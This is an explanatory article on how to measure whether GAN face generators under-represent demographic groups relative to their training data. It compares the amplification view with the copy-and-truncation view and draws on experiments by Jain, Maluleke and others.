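# Demographic skew in GAN face generators: how to tell whether a generator under-represents a group relative to its training data

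## What it means for a face generator to under-represent a group

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning system that learns from examples to produce new ones of the same kind. A GAN trained on photographs of faces produces pictures of people who do not exist. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced the design. Diffusion models, which build a picture by removing noise in steps, have since matched or passed GANs in image quality, but much of the research on demographic skew in synthetic faces concerns GANs.

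Collections of face photographs rarely contain all groups in equal numbers. A generator trained on them may reproduce that mix, or it may produce some group less often than it appears in the photographs. These cases are hard to tell apart, and people who use synthetic faces sometimes assume the first. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) describes an experiment with faces from a network pre-trained on Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a set of 70,000 photographs from Flickr. The experimenters assumed that the output inherits the distribution of the training set. They then labelled the generated faces with software and resampled them to match the racial mix of the 2020 US Census, so they relied little on the assumption, but a user who doesn't count the groups in the output relies on it entirely.

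### How a GAN learns to make faces

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns a list of random numbers into an image. In StyleGAN, the face generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, built at the chip company NVIDIA, the list has 512 entries. A new list gives a new face; the same list gives the same face again, apart from details such as the placement of single hairs. No entry in the list stands for age or skin tone by design. Training ties regions of the space of random inputs to kinds of face, so a group's share of the output is simply the share of random inputs that lead to faces of that group. (This is also why truncation, which pulls the inputs toward their average to get cleaner pictures, can change the share without any change to the network.)

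The discriminator takes an image and returns a score. In the original design, the score lies between 0 and 1 and estimates the probability that the image is a training photograph rather than a generated one. Training alternates between the two networks. One step adjusts the discriminator to score real photographs higher and generated images lower, and the next adjusts the generator so that its images score higher. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police, with each side forcing the other to improve. The generator learns about the training data only through the discriminator's scores and never receives the photographs directly.

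In symbols, with *x* a training photograph, *z* a random input, *G* the generator and *D* the discriminator, the two networks pull in opposite directions on one quantity:

min over *G*, max over *D* of  E[log *D*(*x*)] + E[log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*)))]

Goodfellow and colleagues proved what would happen in the ideal case. For any fixed generator, the best possible discriminator gives an image the score

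*D*\*(*x*) = *p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) / (*p*<sub>data</sub>(*x*) + *p*<sub>g</sub>(*x*))

where *p*<sub>data</sub> is the density of such images in the data and *p*<sub>g</sub> their density in the output. Suppose that a group makes up 4% of the training set and 3% of the output, and that the generated faces match the real ones in every other respect. The ideal discriminator then scores faces from the group at 4/(4 + 3), or about 0.57, and all other faces at 96/(96 + 97), or just under 0.50. The higher score rewards faces from the group, and training pushes the generator to make more of them. The push stops when the two distributions coincide and every image scores exactly one half. With unlimited data, unlimited network capacity and a discriminator kept at its optimum, then, every group would appear in the output exactly as often as in the training data.

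The push is weak, however. In Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, the best value the generator can reach is −log 4, or −1.3863. An otherwise perfect generator that makes the group 3% of its output instead of 4% reaches −1.3856. One that drops the group altogether reaches about −1.358. A real discriminator may well fail to detect differences this small.

Goodfellow and colleagues noted that a real network can represent only a limited family of distributions. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) pointed out that the ideal result needs a very expressive discriminator and a very large number of examples, and that neither condition holds in practice. They showed that training can look successful while the generated distribution remains far from the target. In an extreme case, called mode collapse, a GAN stops producing some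 kinds of image that its training data contain. The theory therefore allows a generator to under-represent a group, but it does not show that a given generator must do so, or by how much, so only counting can establish a gap.

### Three shares and three gaps

Measuring under-representation requires choosing what to compare. The *training share* is the fraction of the generator's training images that show a group. The *generated share* is the fraction of its output, under stated sampling settings, that shows the group. The *population share* is the group's fraction of a real population, such as the world's or a country's. If a group makes up 13% of a population, 4% of a training set and 3% of a generator's output, the training share is 9 percentage points below the population share, and the generated share is 1 point below the training share and 10 points below the population share.

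| Comparison | Absolute gap | Relative gap | Where the gap arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training share minus population share | −9 points | −69% | Collection of the photographs |
| Generated share minus population share | −10 points | −77% | Collection and generation together |
| Generated share minus training share | −1 point | −25% | The generator and its sampling settings |

Only the last row shows whether the generator under-represents the group relative to its training data. This difference is the *representation gap*, and it is negative when the group's share is smaller in the output than in the training data. A critic who compared the output with the population would find a shortfall of ten points and might blame the network, though nine of those points come from the training data. A generator that reproduced the group's share of the data exactly would still fall nine points short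 of the population. One that increased the group's share from 4% to 6% would fall seven points short, so it would look biased against the group even though it over-represented the group relative to its data.

Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) make the same criticism of research on diffusion models in *How I Met Your Bias*. They argue that the term "bias amplification" presupposes a baseline, and that comparing a model's output with real-world statistics cannot show whether the model amplified the bias in its training data or merely replicated it. The remedy depends on which occurred, because an imbalance copied from the training data calls for different photographs, while one the model added calls for changes to training or sampling.

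Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, put the point in a formula. They define the bias of any set of images as a group's share in it minus the group's share in some ideal reference. Subtract the bias of the data from the bias of the output, and the reference cancels:

(generated − ideal) − (training − ideal) = generated − training

People who disagree about the ideal mix of faces can therefore still agree on the size of the representation gap. Zhang and colleagues report the size of the difference without its sign. The sign is needed to identify under-representation, because without it a group that gains a point looks the same as a group that loses one.

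Comparing a generator's output with a population is also legitimate, but it serves a different purpose. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) generated 56,000 faces with eight text-to-image models. Three of the models produced white faces more than 80% of the time, while white people make up about 11% of the world's population. That excess matters to anyone who sees or uses the pictures, but the comparison does not show how much of it was already in the models' training images. The 11% is also a rough estimate, because no direct global statistics on race exist. Wei and colleagues assigned whole countries and regions to racial groups and added up their inhabitants, with corrections from national censuses for countries such as the United States.

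Some researchers use a different standard, equal shares. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) define a generator as fair with respect to sex if it produces male and female faces with equal probability. A generator that reproduced the proportions of an unbalanced training set would fail by this standard, while one that cut a group from 60% of the data to 50% of the output would pass, despite a representation gap of minus ten points.

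The size of a gap also depends on whether it is expressed in absolute or relative terms. If a group makes up 4% of the training set but 3% of the generated faces, its share has fallen by one percentage point, or by a quarter. Among 10,000 generated faces, about 300 would be from the group, compared with about 400 from a faithful generator. For a group that makes up half of the training set, the same one-point loss would remove one in fifty of its faces, which few users would notice. Readers given only the absolute or the relative figure can't work out the other without the group's training share.

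### Copied, exaggerated and unequal imbalance

A skewed output can come about in more than one way. Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, distinguish three:

- *Data distribution bias*: the generator replicates an imbalance in the training data.
- *Symmetric algorithmic bias*: the output exaggerates the imbalance, whichever group happens to be the minority.
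- *Asymmetric algorithmic bias*: the effects differ between particular groups, whether or not they depend on how common each group is in the data.

Two imaginary training sets show how the definitions differ. In one, 20% of the faces are Black and 80% are white; in the other, the proportions are reversed. If the generators reproduce the training proportions, the minority stays at 20% in both outputs. If they exaggerate the imbalance symmetrically, the minority falls in both outputs, say to 15%, whichever group it is. If Black faces fall to 15% when they are the minority but white faces stay at 20% when they are the minority, the effect is asymmetric.

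Testing one generator trained on one dataset cannot show which kind of algorithmic bias the generator has. Black faces are a small minority in FFHQ, so if a generator trained on it produced a smaller share of Black faces than the dataset contains, the shortfall could equally reflect a general tendency to shrink minorities or a specific disadvantage for Black faces. Telling these apart requires training sets in which each group is the minority in turn. Maluleke and colleagues built three training sets from FairFace, a collection of 108,501 photographs labeled by race, sex and age. Each set had 12,000 images, and the proportions of Black to white faces were 80 to 20, 50 to 50 and 20 to 80.

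An even split is the cleanest test for asymmetry, because neither group is a minority in the training data. In *RepFair-GAN*, Kenfack, Sabbagh and colleagues (2022) ran this test on photographs of house numbers. They put a dark filter over half of the images, trained a simple GAN on the full set, and found that about 60% of the output was dark and 40% normal. The normal images therefore had a representation gap of about minus ten points, even though the data had no imbalance for the GAN to copy or exaggerate. The result shows that the effect can occur in a GAN, but it is weak evidence of how large the effect would be in a modern face generator, because the images were not faces and the GAN was far cruder than StyleGAN.

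Maluleke and colleagues apply their classification to image quality as well as to how often each group appears. A group with a representation gap of zero keeps its full share of the output, but its images can still be worse.

### Why both shares are estimates

As Teo and colleagues observe, a generator can in theory make an unlimited number of images, so a group's share of its output is a probability that researchers must estimate from a sample. The training set is finite and could be labeled in full, but researchers often label only part of it. The figure of 4% for Black faces in FFHQ, for example, comes from 1,000 images that Maluleke and colleagues drew at random, so it rests on about 40 faces. A different 1,000 images could well have given 3% or 5%. When both shares are estimated from samples, the difference between them is subject to the sampling error of both.

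Labelling also adds error, because the person or software deciding which faces belong to the group will get some wrong. If a labeller wrongly places one in a hundred outsiders in a group whose true share is 4%, the measured share rises by almost one percentage point, as much as the gap in the example above. Zhang and colleagues reduce the effect of these errors by running the same classifier on real and generated images, which helps to the extent that it errs in the same way on both.

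"Wrong" needs a qualification here, because every label in this field is a *perceived label*: a viewer's or a classifier's judgement from the image alone. A generated face belongs to no real person, so there is no identity for the label to match. Wei and colleagues therefore write of male-coded and female-coded faces and treat their figures as a record of what the images show. The people in the training photographs do have identities, but nobody asked them how they identify. Even if someone had, the comparison would still need perceived labels for the training images, because those are the only labels the generated images can have.

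Perceived labels are more stable for some categories than for others. Maluleke and colleagues had crowd workers relabel 1,000 FairFace images and found 76% agreement with the dataset's labels. Confusion was lowest between faces perceived as Black and as white, which is one reason their study concentrates on those two groups. Wei and colleagues found that 19 human raters identified white, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. A measured representation gap for Latino faces is therefore much less reliable than one for Black faces, even when the sample is large.

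### Three views of the gap

Researchers disagree about how the mix of groups in a GAN's output compares with that in its training data. Some think GANs amplify the imbalance in their data, so that small groups become smaller still. The usual evidence is a set of experiments by Jain and colleagues on skewed sets of faces. The theory of limited discriminators also supports this view. Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, found that the variety of a simple GAN's output grew with the size of its discriminator. Maluleke and colleagues hold that GANs copy the racial mix of their training data and that truncation introduces the skew when images are sampled. Grissom, Lei and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator*, found that the discriminator of StyleGAN3, a later version of StyleGAN, gives lower scores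 to darker faces in ways that the make-up of the training data does not explain. They infer that the generator, which learns from those scores, will be biased too.

Much of the disagreement is about three questions of measurement. The first is what share of the training set the group made up, since an error of one percentage point in a 4% share can create or erase a measured gap. The second is whether a study examined enough images to detect or rule out a gap of the disputed size. The third is whether the labels on both real and generated faces were accurate enough to make a difference between two small percentages meaningful.

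## The view that GANs amplify the imbalance in their training data

On this view, a GAN further reduces the share of groups that are already scarce in its training data, so a group with a fifth of the training photographs might make up only a tenth of the generated faces. Its supporters rely on an argument about how GANs learn and on two experiments with DCGAN (Deep Convolutional GAN), an early and widely used design. In both experiments, viewers labelled a far smaller share of the generated faces than of the training faces as feminine or non-white. The argument makes such a loss plausible but does not show that it must happen, and the experiments do not show whether the generator or the viewers' labelling caused the drop.

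### How rarity could weaken the training signal

*A Study on Generative Adversarial Networks Exacerbating Social Data Bias* (Jain, 2020) gives the fullest account of the mechanism, starting with the number of examples the discriminator receives. Suppose a group makes up 4% of the training set and the discriminator trains on 64 photographs at a time. An average batch contains two or three faces from the group, and about one batch in fourteen contains none. The discriminator therefore gets little training in telling the group's real faces from generated ones.

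The generator learns only from the scores its own images receive. If few of its random inputs produce faces from the group early in training, it gets few corrections that would improve those faces or make more inputs produce them, so it continues to make few. This cycle can affect any kind of image that the generator rarely makes at the start, even one that is common in the training data.

Jain adds a step that applies only to unbalanced data and depends on a change practitioners usually make to the original formula. Instead of minimising log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))), the generator minimises −log *D*(*G*(*z*)), which gives it stronger corrections early in training, when its images are poor and their scores are close to 0. The slope of this function has size 1/*D*, so corrections weaken as scores rise, with the slope falling from 2.5 at a score of 0.4 to 1.25 at 0.8. A discriminator trained on few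 minority faces will tend to score generated ones too high. The generator then gets weaker corrections for minority faces than for majority faces and learns to make them less well. The overall objective does little to prevent this, since a generator that drops a 4% group altogether scores only slightly worse under Goodfellow and colleagues' formula.

That last step is open to doubt. Other things being equal, the generator is rewarded for making more of whatever the discriminator scores highly, so a discriminator that is lenient toward minority faces could raise their share. Kenfack and colleagues similarly suggest that the generator drifts toward the group on which the discriminator performs worse. If the discriminator performs worse on small groups, as Jain assumes, the two hypotheses make opposite predictions about which group loses share.

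There is some evidence that the way the discriminator is trained can alter the mix of groups in a GAN's output. Kenfack and colleagues trained a GAN on handwritten digits, half on black backgrounds and half on white, and it produced too many with black backgrounds. They then capped the size of the corrections to the discriminator from each group's images, and alternated the groups from batch to batch. The difference between the two groups' shares fell from about 18% to 3%. Neither group was rare, so this experiment doesn't show whether GANs under-represent rare groups. They also retrained their GAN for house numbers with the normal images cut to 40%, 30% and 20% of the data. Darkened images made up the rest, and they dominated the output each time. But the GAN had also favoured dark images when the split was even, and they never tested dark images as the minority, so rarity may not have been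 the cause.

An experiment by Jain with computer-made pictures of simple objects gives the mechanism better support. Each picture showed two objects, each a red, blue or green cone, cylinder or sphere, which allows 81 combinations. One training set of 80,028 pictures contained all combinations equally often. In another, of 133,650 pictures, some combinations were almost nine times as common as others. Three DCGANs were trained on each set, and 1,000 pictures from each network were sorted by hand. Even with the balanced set, the most frequent combination in the output appeared almost eight times as often as the least frequent. With the unbalanced set, the output differed more from the training data, and the missing combinations were mostly ones that had been rare in that data. In the pictures from one of these three networks, 45 combinations were absent and a single combination made up over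 a fifth of the total.

A sample of 1,000 might miss a few rare combinations by chance, but not 45. So a DCGAN can lose small categories, as the amplification view predicts. The categories were very small, though, averaging just over 1% each, and the extreme result came from one training run.

### What the birthday test measures

Supporters of this view often describe amplification as a consequence of mode collapse. The best-known evidence of mode collapse in face generators comes from a test that Arora and Zhang devised in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* It borrows from the birthday paradox. Among 23 people, the odds are better than even that two share a birthday, although there are 366 possible dates. For *N* equally likely faces, the chance that a sample of *M* contains a repeat is roughly

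1 − exp(−*M*² / 2*N*)

By the same formula, if samples of a certain size usually contain a repeat, the number of distinct faces is probably no larger than about the square of the sample size.

Generated images almost never match pixel for pixel, so the test looks for near-duplicates. A program picks out the 20 most similar pairs in a sample, a person inspects them, and the experimenter repeats the procedure with new samples. Arora and Zhang applied it to a DCGAN trained on CelebA, a set of over 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels for each. Samples of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time. Squaring 400 gives an estimate of 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the training set contains, and the full formula gives about 115,000. With another design, Adversarially Learned Inference, duplicates were that frequent only in samples of about 1,000, which suggests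 about a million distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not closely match any training photograph, so the networks had not simply memorised their data.

These are rough estimates, because the formula assumes that all faces are equally likely. Arora and Zhang point out that a generator that produced one face 10% of the time would probably repeat it within 20 images, however many other faces it could make. They regard such unevenness as a failure in its own right. The test is still good evidence that early GANs produced much less variety than real faces have.

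The birthday test does not provide evidence that the mix of groups changed. Take a training set of 200,000 faces, 20% of them from one group, and a generator that can make only 100,000 distinct faces, all equally often. If 20,000 of those faces are from the group, variety has halved in every group and the group's generated share is still 20%. If only 10,000 are from the group, its share has fallen to 10%. The test gives the same result in both cases because it counts distinct faces without regard to group.

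The theory behind the test has the same weakness. As Jain describes the theorem of Arora, Ge and colleagues, a discriminator of limited size may fail to reject a generator that only picks from a random sample of the training distribution. But a large random sample closely matches the proportions of the distribution it came from. If a group makes up 4% of the data, its share of a random sample of 160,000 will almost always lie between 3.8% and 4.2%. Such a generator would badly lack variety and still have a representation gap close to zero. The theorem does not show that the lost faces came disproportionately from small groups, which is necessary to infer amplification from mode collapse.

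Zhang and colleagues likewise distinguish diversity measures, which concern the kinds of image a model covers, from bias, which concerns their relative proportions. In a more recent experiment on faces, they trained BigGAN, a larger and later design than DCGAN, on CelebA and compared it with a large diffusion model that had a similar image-quality score. Attribute shares in BigGAN's output differed considerably more from the data than those in the diffusion model's output, and Zhang and colleagues suggest mode collapse as a possible reason. This modestly supports the amplification view, but they did not measure how far BigGAN had collapsed. Their figures also average the size of shifts across attributes such as bangs and eyeglasses, ignoring direction, so they do not show whether minorities shrank.

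### The experiments on engineers' faces

The direct evidence comes from *Imagining an Engineer* (Jain, Manikonda and colleagues, 2018), an Arizona State University study that deliberately chose a profession with a skewed demographic makeup. The researchers collected photographs from the staff pages of eight American universities and from the Google Scholar profiles of artificial intelligence researchers. Software found and cropped the faces, which left 13,634 headshots. The researchers trained a DCGAN on these for 925 epochs, or passes through the data. They then drew 60 real and 60 generated faces at random and recruited 60 crowd workers to label them as having mostly masculine features, mostly feminine features or neither, and as having white skin, non-white skin or "can't tell". A label counted if at least eight of 15 workers chose it.

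By this rule, feminine faces fell from 16.67% of the real images (10 images) to 5.08% of the generated ones (3 images), and non-white faces fell from 30.91% (17 images) to 13.56% (8 images).

Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, repeated the experiment with a better design. They reduced 17,245 headshots from the engineering faculties of 47 American universities to 64 by 64 pixels and used them to train two kinds of GAN, DCGAN and ProGAN. ProGAN learns to make small images before larger ones and produces sharper faces. Because two runs of the same GAN on the same data can differ, they trained each kind three times from different random starting points (seeds), for 50 epochs each time. Workers labelled 50 real faces and 50 from each seed, or 150 for each kind of GAN. No worker saw both real and generated faces.

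DCGAN again showed large losses. Feminine faces fell from 20% to 6.67%, and non-white faces from 24% to 1.33%, which is two faces in 150. With ProGAN, non-white faces fell to 11.33%, but feminine faces did not fall significantly. In another test, Microsoft's face-analysis software labeled sex in 5,000 real images and 5,000 from each of three GANs. The third GAN, AdaGAN, includes measures against mode collapse, as ProGAN does, but its images were much blurrier.

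| Experiment | Labels from | Feminine or female share, real → generated | Non-white share, real → generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, 2018: DCGAN | Crowd workers | 16.67% → 5.08% | 30.91% → 13.56% |
| Jain and colleagues, 2020: DCGAN | Crowd workers | 20% → 6.67% | 24% → 1.33% |
| The same: ProGAN | Crowd workers | No significant loss from 20% | 24% → 11.33% |
| The same: DCGAN | Software | 16.5% → 11.8% | Not labelled |
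| The same: ProGAN | Software | 16.5% → 14.8% | Not labelled |
| The same: AdaGAN | Software | 16.5% → 3.9% | Not labelled |

The strongest point in favour of this view is that every measured change is towards amplification, across two sets of photographs and two kinds of labeller. The size of the effect is much less certain. For DCGAN, the workers' labels imply that the feminine share fell by two-thirds, while the software's labels, which cover far more images, imply a fall of a little over a quarter. Samples as small as the workers' can overstate a gap considerably, and re-tests of these results are more mixed than the published significance levels.

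The results also fit the proposed mechanism less well than they first appear to. Women made up roughly a fifth of the faculty photographs, so the discriminator would receive about 13 photographs of women in a batch of 64, and almost never a batch without any. If DCGAN did lose most of the feminine faces, a simple lack of examples is a poor explanation.

In another demonstration, Jain and colleagues trained CycleGAN, which converts one kind of picture into another, to make celebrities look like engineering professors. They observed that it lightened the skin of non-white celebrities and gave women more masculine features, but they did not count how often this happened. The network also added glasses. Most of the professors were white men, so learning to make a face look more like a typical professor's could produce all of these changes without mode collapse.

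### Worse faces, or worse labels

Supporters of the amplification view also claim that the minority faces a GAN does produce look worse. Jain and colleagues base this claim on how far workers agreed when labelling the images. They raised the number of votes a label needed and counted the images that still qualified. For real faces, the proportions hardly changed. For DCGAN's faces, the feminine and non-white proportions dropped as the threshold rose, while the masculine and white proportions held steady. For ProGAN's faces, only the non-white proportion dropped. The researchers conclude that the generator had learned to make convincing majority faces but not minority ones, as one would expect if it received fewer or weaker corrections for minority faces.

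Jain's thesis also gives another possible explanation for these votes, which is that workers may default to "masculine" and "white" when an image is ambiguous. DCGAN's faces are small and blurry, and blur removes many of the cues people use to recognise a woman's face. For every DCGAN face in the thesis experiment, at least three workers chose masculine and at least seven chose white. If workers did default this way, a generator could reproduce the training mix exactly and still appear to have lost much of the minority group. For a true 20% share of feminine faces to be measured as 6.67%, the majority vote would have to miss two in three of them.

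Jain replies that workers had an option for ambiguous faces and rarely used it, with no image receiving more than four votes for "neither" or "can't tell". This does not answer the objection, because workers who defaulted to "masculine" for ambiguous faces would also have rarely chosen "neither".

The software results also suggest that blur is part of the explanation. ProGAN and AdaGAN both include measures against mode collapse, so if mode collapse were the main cause of the missing women, both should have lost fewer of them than DCGAN. ProGAN, which had the sharpest images, lost the fewest, but AdaGAN, which had the blurriest, lost the most. The software returned "can't tell" for 3.1% of the real faces and 11.8% of AdaGAN's, yet the share it labelled male also rose, from 80.4% to 84.3%. This would happen if the software tended to label unclear faces as male. The results don't prove that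 blur contributed, because AdaGAN may have collapsed despite its design, and a generator can lose women and blur its images at the same time.

Training the same GANs on a set made up mostly of women would help to separate the explanations. If GANs amplify imbalance, men would then be under-represented, whereas if labellers tend to read blurred faces as masculine, women would appear under-represented even as the majority. Neither experiment on engineers included such a set, so both explanations predict the same result in those experiments, too few women.

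### Amplification in other kinds of model

More recent studies have looked for amplification in models other than GANs. Only one of them also counted groups in the output of a GAN trained on faces, and that GAN's training sets were evenly split, so these studies can't confirm or refute the results above. They are still relevant to the assumption behind those results, that training tends to favour whatever is common in the data.

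The clearest evidence of amplification comes from diffusion models. In *Deeper Diffusion Models Amplify Bias*, Hakemi, Hassan and colleagues (2025) trained a series of them with different numbers of encoding blocks, the stages that compress an image into a more abstract form. The training data, CelebA, was 58.32% female and 41.68% male. With two blocks, 59.67% of 10,000 generated faces were female, close to the share in the data. The female share rose with every added block and reached 71.15% with six. A large model with only two blocks produced 59.15%, which suggests that the increase came from depth rather than the number of parameters.

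A gap of almost 13 points in a sample of 10,000 is far too large to be chance. Hakemi and colleagues argue that it arises because deeper models blend neighbouring training images, and the blends tend to resemble the majority. This explanation does not involve a discriminator, which diffusion models lack. The models also became more varied as they became more skewed. A standard measure of the average visual difference between generated images rose from 22.91 with two blocks to 29.12 with six. Skew can therefore increase while variety also increases, at least in diffusion models, which is a further reason not to treat evidence of mode collapse as evidence of a changed group mix.

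It is also uncertain whether diffusion models favour a group because it is the majority. In *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, Perera and Patel (2023) trained a diffusion model on the Black and white faces in FairFace, and the white share rose from 57.47% in the data to 66% in the output. But diffusion models trained on evenly split subsets also strongly favoured white faces, so some or all of the rise may reflect something about the two groups of photographs rather than the white majority. StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN in the same study, kept the even racial mix. Hakemi and colleagues cannot rule out a similar asymmetry, because women were the majority in all their training data for faces.

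There is some theoretical support for the idea that models tend to learn the majority first. In *When majority rules, minority loses*, Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues (2025) split a model's total error into majority and minority parts. When the minority part is small, almost every adjustment that reduces the total error also reduces the majority's error, so training at first proceeds much as it would without the minority. The model can still learn the minority's features, but it may need much more training. In one experiment, a network classifying satellite images, about 3% of which were bluish, took 45% longer to reach 90% accuracy on the bluish images than to reach 90% overall. On census data in which high-income women made up 3%, the extra training was 416%.

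A discriminator is also a classifier, so it may well learn to recognise real minority faces late. But the theory assumes a fixed target, and in a GAN each network's target shifts as the other improves. The theory also implies that a shortfall should shrink with longer training, and the experiments on engineers don't show this. DCGAN lost about two-thirds of the feminine share after 925 epochs in one study and after 50 in the other. The studies used different photographs and had few labelled faces, so this is weak evidence at most.

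The most recent of these studies, *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (Archbold, Hassan and Cheung, 2026), found that small groups do not always lose most. It examined diffusion models trained under differential privacy, which adds noise to training so that no single photograph has much influence on the result. The researchers generated faces with the same mix of labels as the original data and trained a classifier on them. They then measured how much worse this classifier recognised each group or attribute in real photographs than one trained on faces from a model without privacy. They did this for CelebA and FairFace at two strengths of privacy. Rarer groups lost clearly more in only one of the four cases, FairFace under the weaker privacy setting, where the correlation between a group's share of the data and its loss was −0.73. Even there, faces labelled Latino or Hispanic and faces of people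 in their twenties had large losses, although each group made up more than 15% of the data.

The two cases with stronger privacy are not very informative because the classifiers averaged only 0.548 and 0.514, where 0.5 is chance, so any pattern would be hard to see. At the weaker setting, where the images were still useful, rarity predicted the losses in one dataset but not in the other. Archbold and colleagues suggest that noise more easily destroys attributes visible in only a small part of the face, such as a smile or glasses, however common those attributes are.

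## The view that GANs copy the training mix and sampling settings skew it

On this view, a well-trained GAN generates each group in about the same proportion as in the training photographs. A shortfall appears later, when someone samples from the generator with settings that favour typical faces. The main support comes from Maluleke and colleagues, who trained generators on sets of faces whose racial mix they had chosen. Their counts are strong evidence that a GAN need not reduce minority groups' shares as drastically as DCGAN appeared to in the experiments on engineers' faces, but weaker evidence that it reproduces the training mix exactly.

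### Generators trained on a chosen mix

Maluleke and colleagues used StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN adapted to small training sets. They trained one generator on each of their three 12,000-image subsets of FairFace, which were 20%, 50% and 80% Black, with the rest white. Each training run processed 25 million images at 128 by 128 pixels, or about 2,000 passes over the subset. They also used a fourth generator, trained on FFHQ.

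The researchers drew 1,000 faces from each generator without truncation. Three crowd workers labelled each face as Black, white, neither, or impossible to determine. To exclude careless workers, the researchers hid test questions among the images and repeated some of them, and they discarded the answers of anyone who got too many wrong or contradicted themselves. They then worked out the Black share among the faces labelled Black or white, leaving out the rest. By the same rule, FFHQ's 4% Black and 69% white faces give a training share of 5.5%. The supplement to the paper by Maluleke and colleagues gives the generated shares:

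| Training data | Black training share | Black generated share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ | 5.5% | 5.7% | 4.0% to 7.4% |
| FairFace, 20% Black | 20% | 20.7% | 17.6% to 23.8% |
| FairFace, 50% Black | 50% | 51.3% | 47.6% to 55.0% |
| FairFace, 80% Black | 80% | 78.4% | 75.3% to 81.5% |

The training share lies inside the interval in every case. A sample of 1,000 images would have clearly shown a drop like the one Jain and colleagues measured for DCGAN, from 20% to 6.67%, but it is too small to rule out a drop from 20% to 18%. In both unbalanced FairFace sets, the minority's share was slightly larger in the generated images than in the training data, at 20.7% for Black faces and 21.6% for white faces. Chance could easily produce increases this small, but amplification would have reduced the minority's share.

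The three FairFace results are stronger evidence than the FFHQ result. Researchers have to estimate the training share in an existing dataset like FFHQ, and here the estimate is based on about 40 Black faces. Maluleke and colleagues set the shares in the FairFace subsets, so they knew them, apart from errors in FairFace's labels.

Each group is the minority in one of the subsets, and all the subsets use the same kind of photograph. The results show neither a general tendency to shrink minorities, which would have lowered the Black share in one subset and the white share in another, nor a disadvantage specific to Black faces, which would have lowered their share in all three. Perera and Patel found that StyleGAN2-ADA kept an even racial mix, which agrees with the result for the evenly mixed subset.

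Maluleke and colleagues trained only one generator on each mix, so the results do not show how much the shares vary between training runs. The faces left out of the count are a bigger concern. The three FairFace generators were trained only on faces labelled Black or white, yet workers placed about 18% of the output in neither category and could not determine the race of another 15%. If those discarded faces came mainly from one group, the remaining two-thirds would give a misleading share. For example, if only a tenth of the faces discarded from the first FairFace generator resembled its Black training faces, the group's true share would be about 17%, not 21%. The workers had a slight tendency to label real white faces as neither, which would inflate the Black share.

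Another result in the supplement makes a large hidden loss less likely. Among the generated faces that workers took for real photographs, the ratios of Black to white faces were 0.26, 1.1 and 3.8, close to the 0.25, 1 and 4 in the training data. These were the most convincing images, so their labels should be the most reliable.

### How truncation changes the mix

StyleGAN makes a face in two stages. A mapping network turns the random input *z* into a second list of 512 numbers, *w*, and a synthesis network turns *w* into an image. Averaging *w* over many random inputs gives a point *w̄*, which produces a sort of average face. Truncation moves each *w* part of the way toward that average:

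*w*′ = *w̄* + ψ(*w* − *w̄*)

At ψ = 1 nothing changes. At ψ = 0.5 every face lies half as far from the average as it does at ψ = 1, and at ψ = 0 every input gives the average face, apart from small details. The gain in picture quality seems modest. In paired comparisons by Maluleke and colleagues, workers preferred faces made at ψ = 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time.

Truncation can remove a group from a generator's output without any change to the network. As a simplification, suppose a single number decides whether a face belongs to the group. The number follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and faces above 1.75, the top 4%, are in the group. Truncation multiplies every number by ψ, so a face stays in the group only if its original number was above 1.75/ψ.

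| ψ | Original number needed | Group's share | Faces in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.75 | 4% | 400 |
| 0.75 | 2.33 | 1% | 98 |
| 0.5 | 3.50 | 0.02% | 2 |

In this example, a group that occupied half of the line would keep that share at any setting, but a group that occupied 80% of the line, including the average, would grow to 95% at ψ = 0.5.

Real generators behave in broadly this way. When Maluleke and colleagues had workers label faces from the FFHQ generator at ψ = 0.5, the Black share fell from 4% to 0%, and the white share rose. They then trained a classifier to sort faces as Black, white or other and ran it on 10,000 images at each of 11 levels of ψ from 0 to 1. The classifier was only 84% accurate, but the trend was large and consistent. Stronger truncation produced more white faces from the FFHQ generator and more Black faces from the generator trained on 80% Black faces. They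 call truncation a *symmetric* bias because it favours whichever group dominates the training data. They also published an animation of 100 faces from the FFHQ generator. With the random inputs held fixed, the group becomes steadily more white as ψ falls.

A much larger count gives similar results. In *Evaluating a face generator from a human perspective*, Pries, Bhulai and van der Mei (2022) ran the same labelling software on all 70,000 FFHQ photographs and on two sets of 100,000 StyleGAN2 faces, one untruncated and one truncated at ψ = 0.5. The software found no face in about a tenth of the photographs and about a tenth of the untruncated images, and left those out.

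| Perceived race | FFHQ | StyleGAN2, ψ = 1 | StyleGAN2, ψ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 57.75% | 57.19% | 77.69% |
| Asian | 19.61% | 20.66% | 10.31% |
| Latino | 10.58% | 10.62% | 7.35% |
| Middle Eastern | 5.13% | 5.01% | 3.46% |
| Black | 5.09% | 5.52% | 0.84% |
| Indian | 1.83% | 1.00% | 0.34% |

Truncation cut the Black share by about 85%. The one-number example implies a larger loss, with a group that began at 5.52% falling to 0.07%. The actual loss may be smaller because hundreds of numbers jointly determine a face, so a group need not lie entirely at one extreme. Labelling errors may also contribute, because software that mislabels a few white faces as Black will count some Black faces even when there are none.

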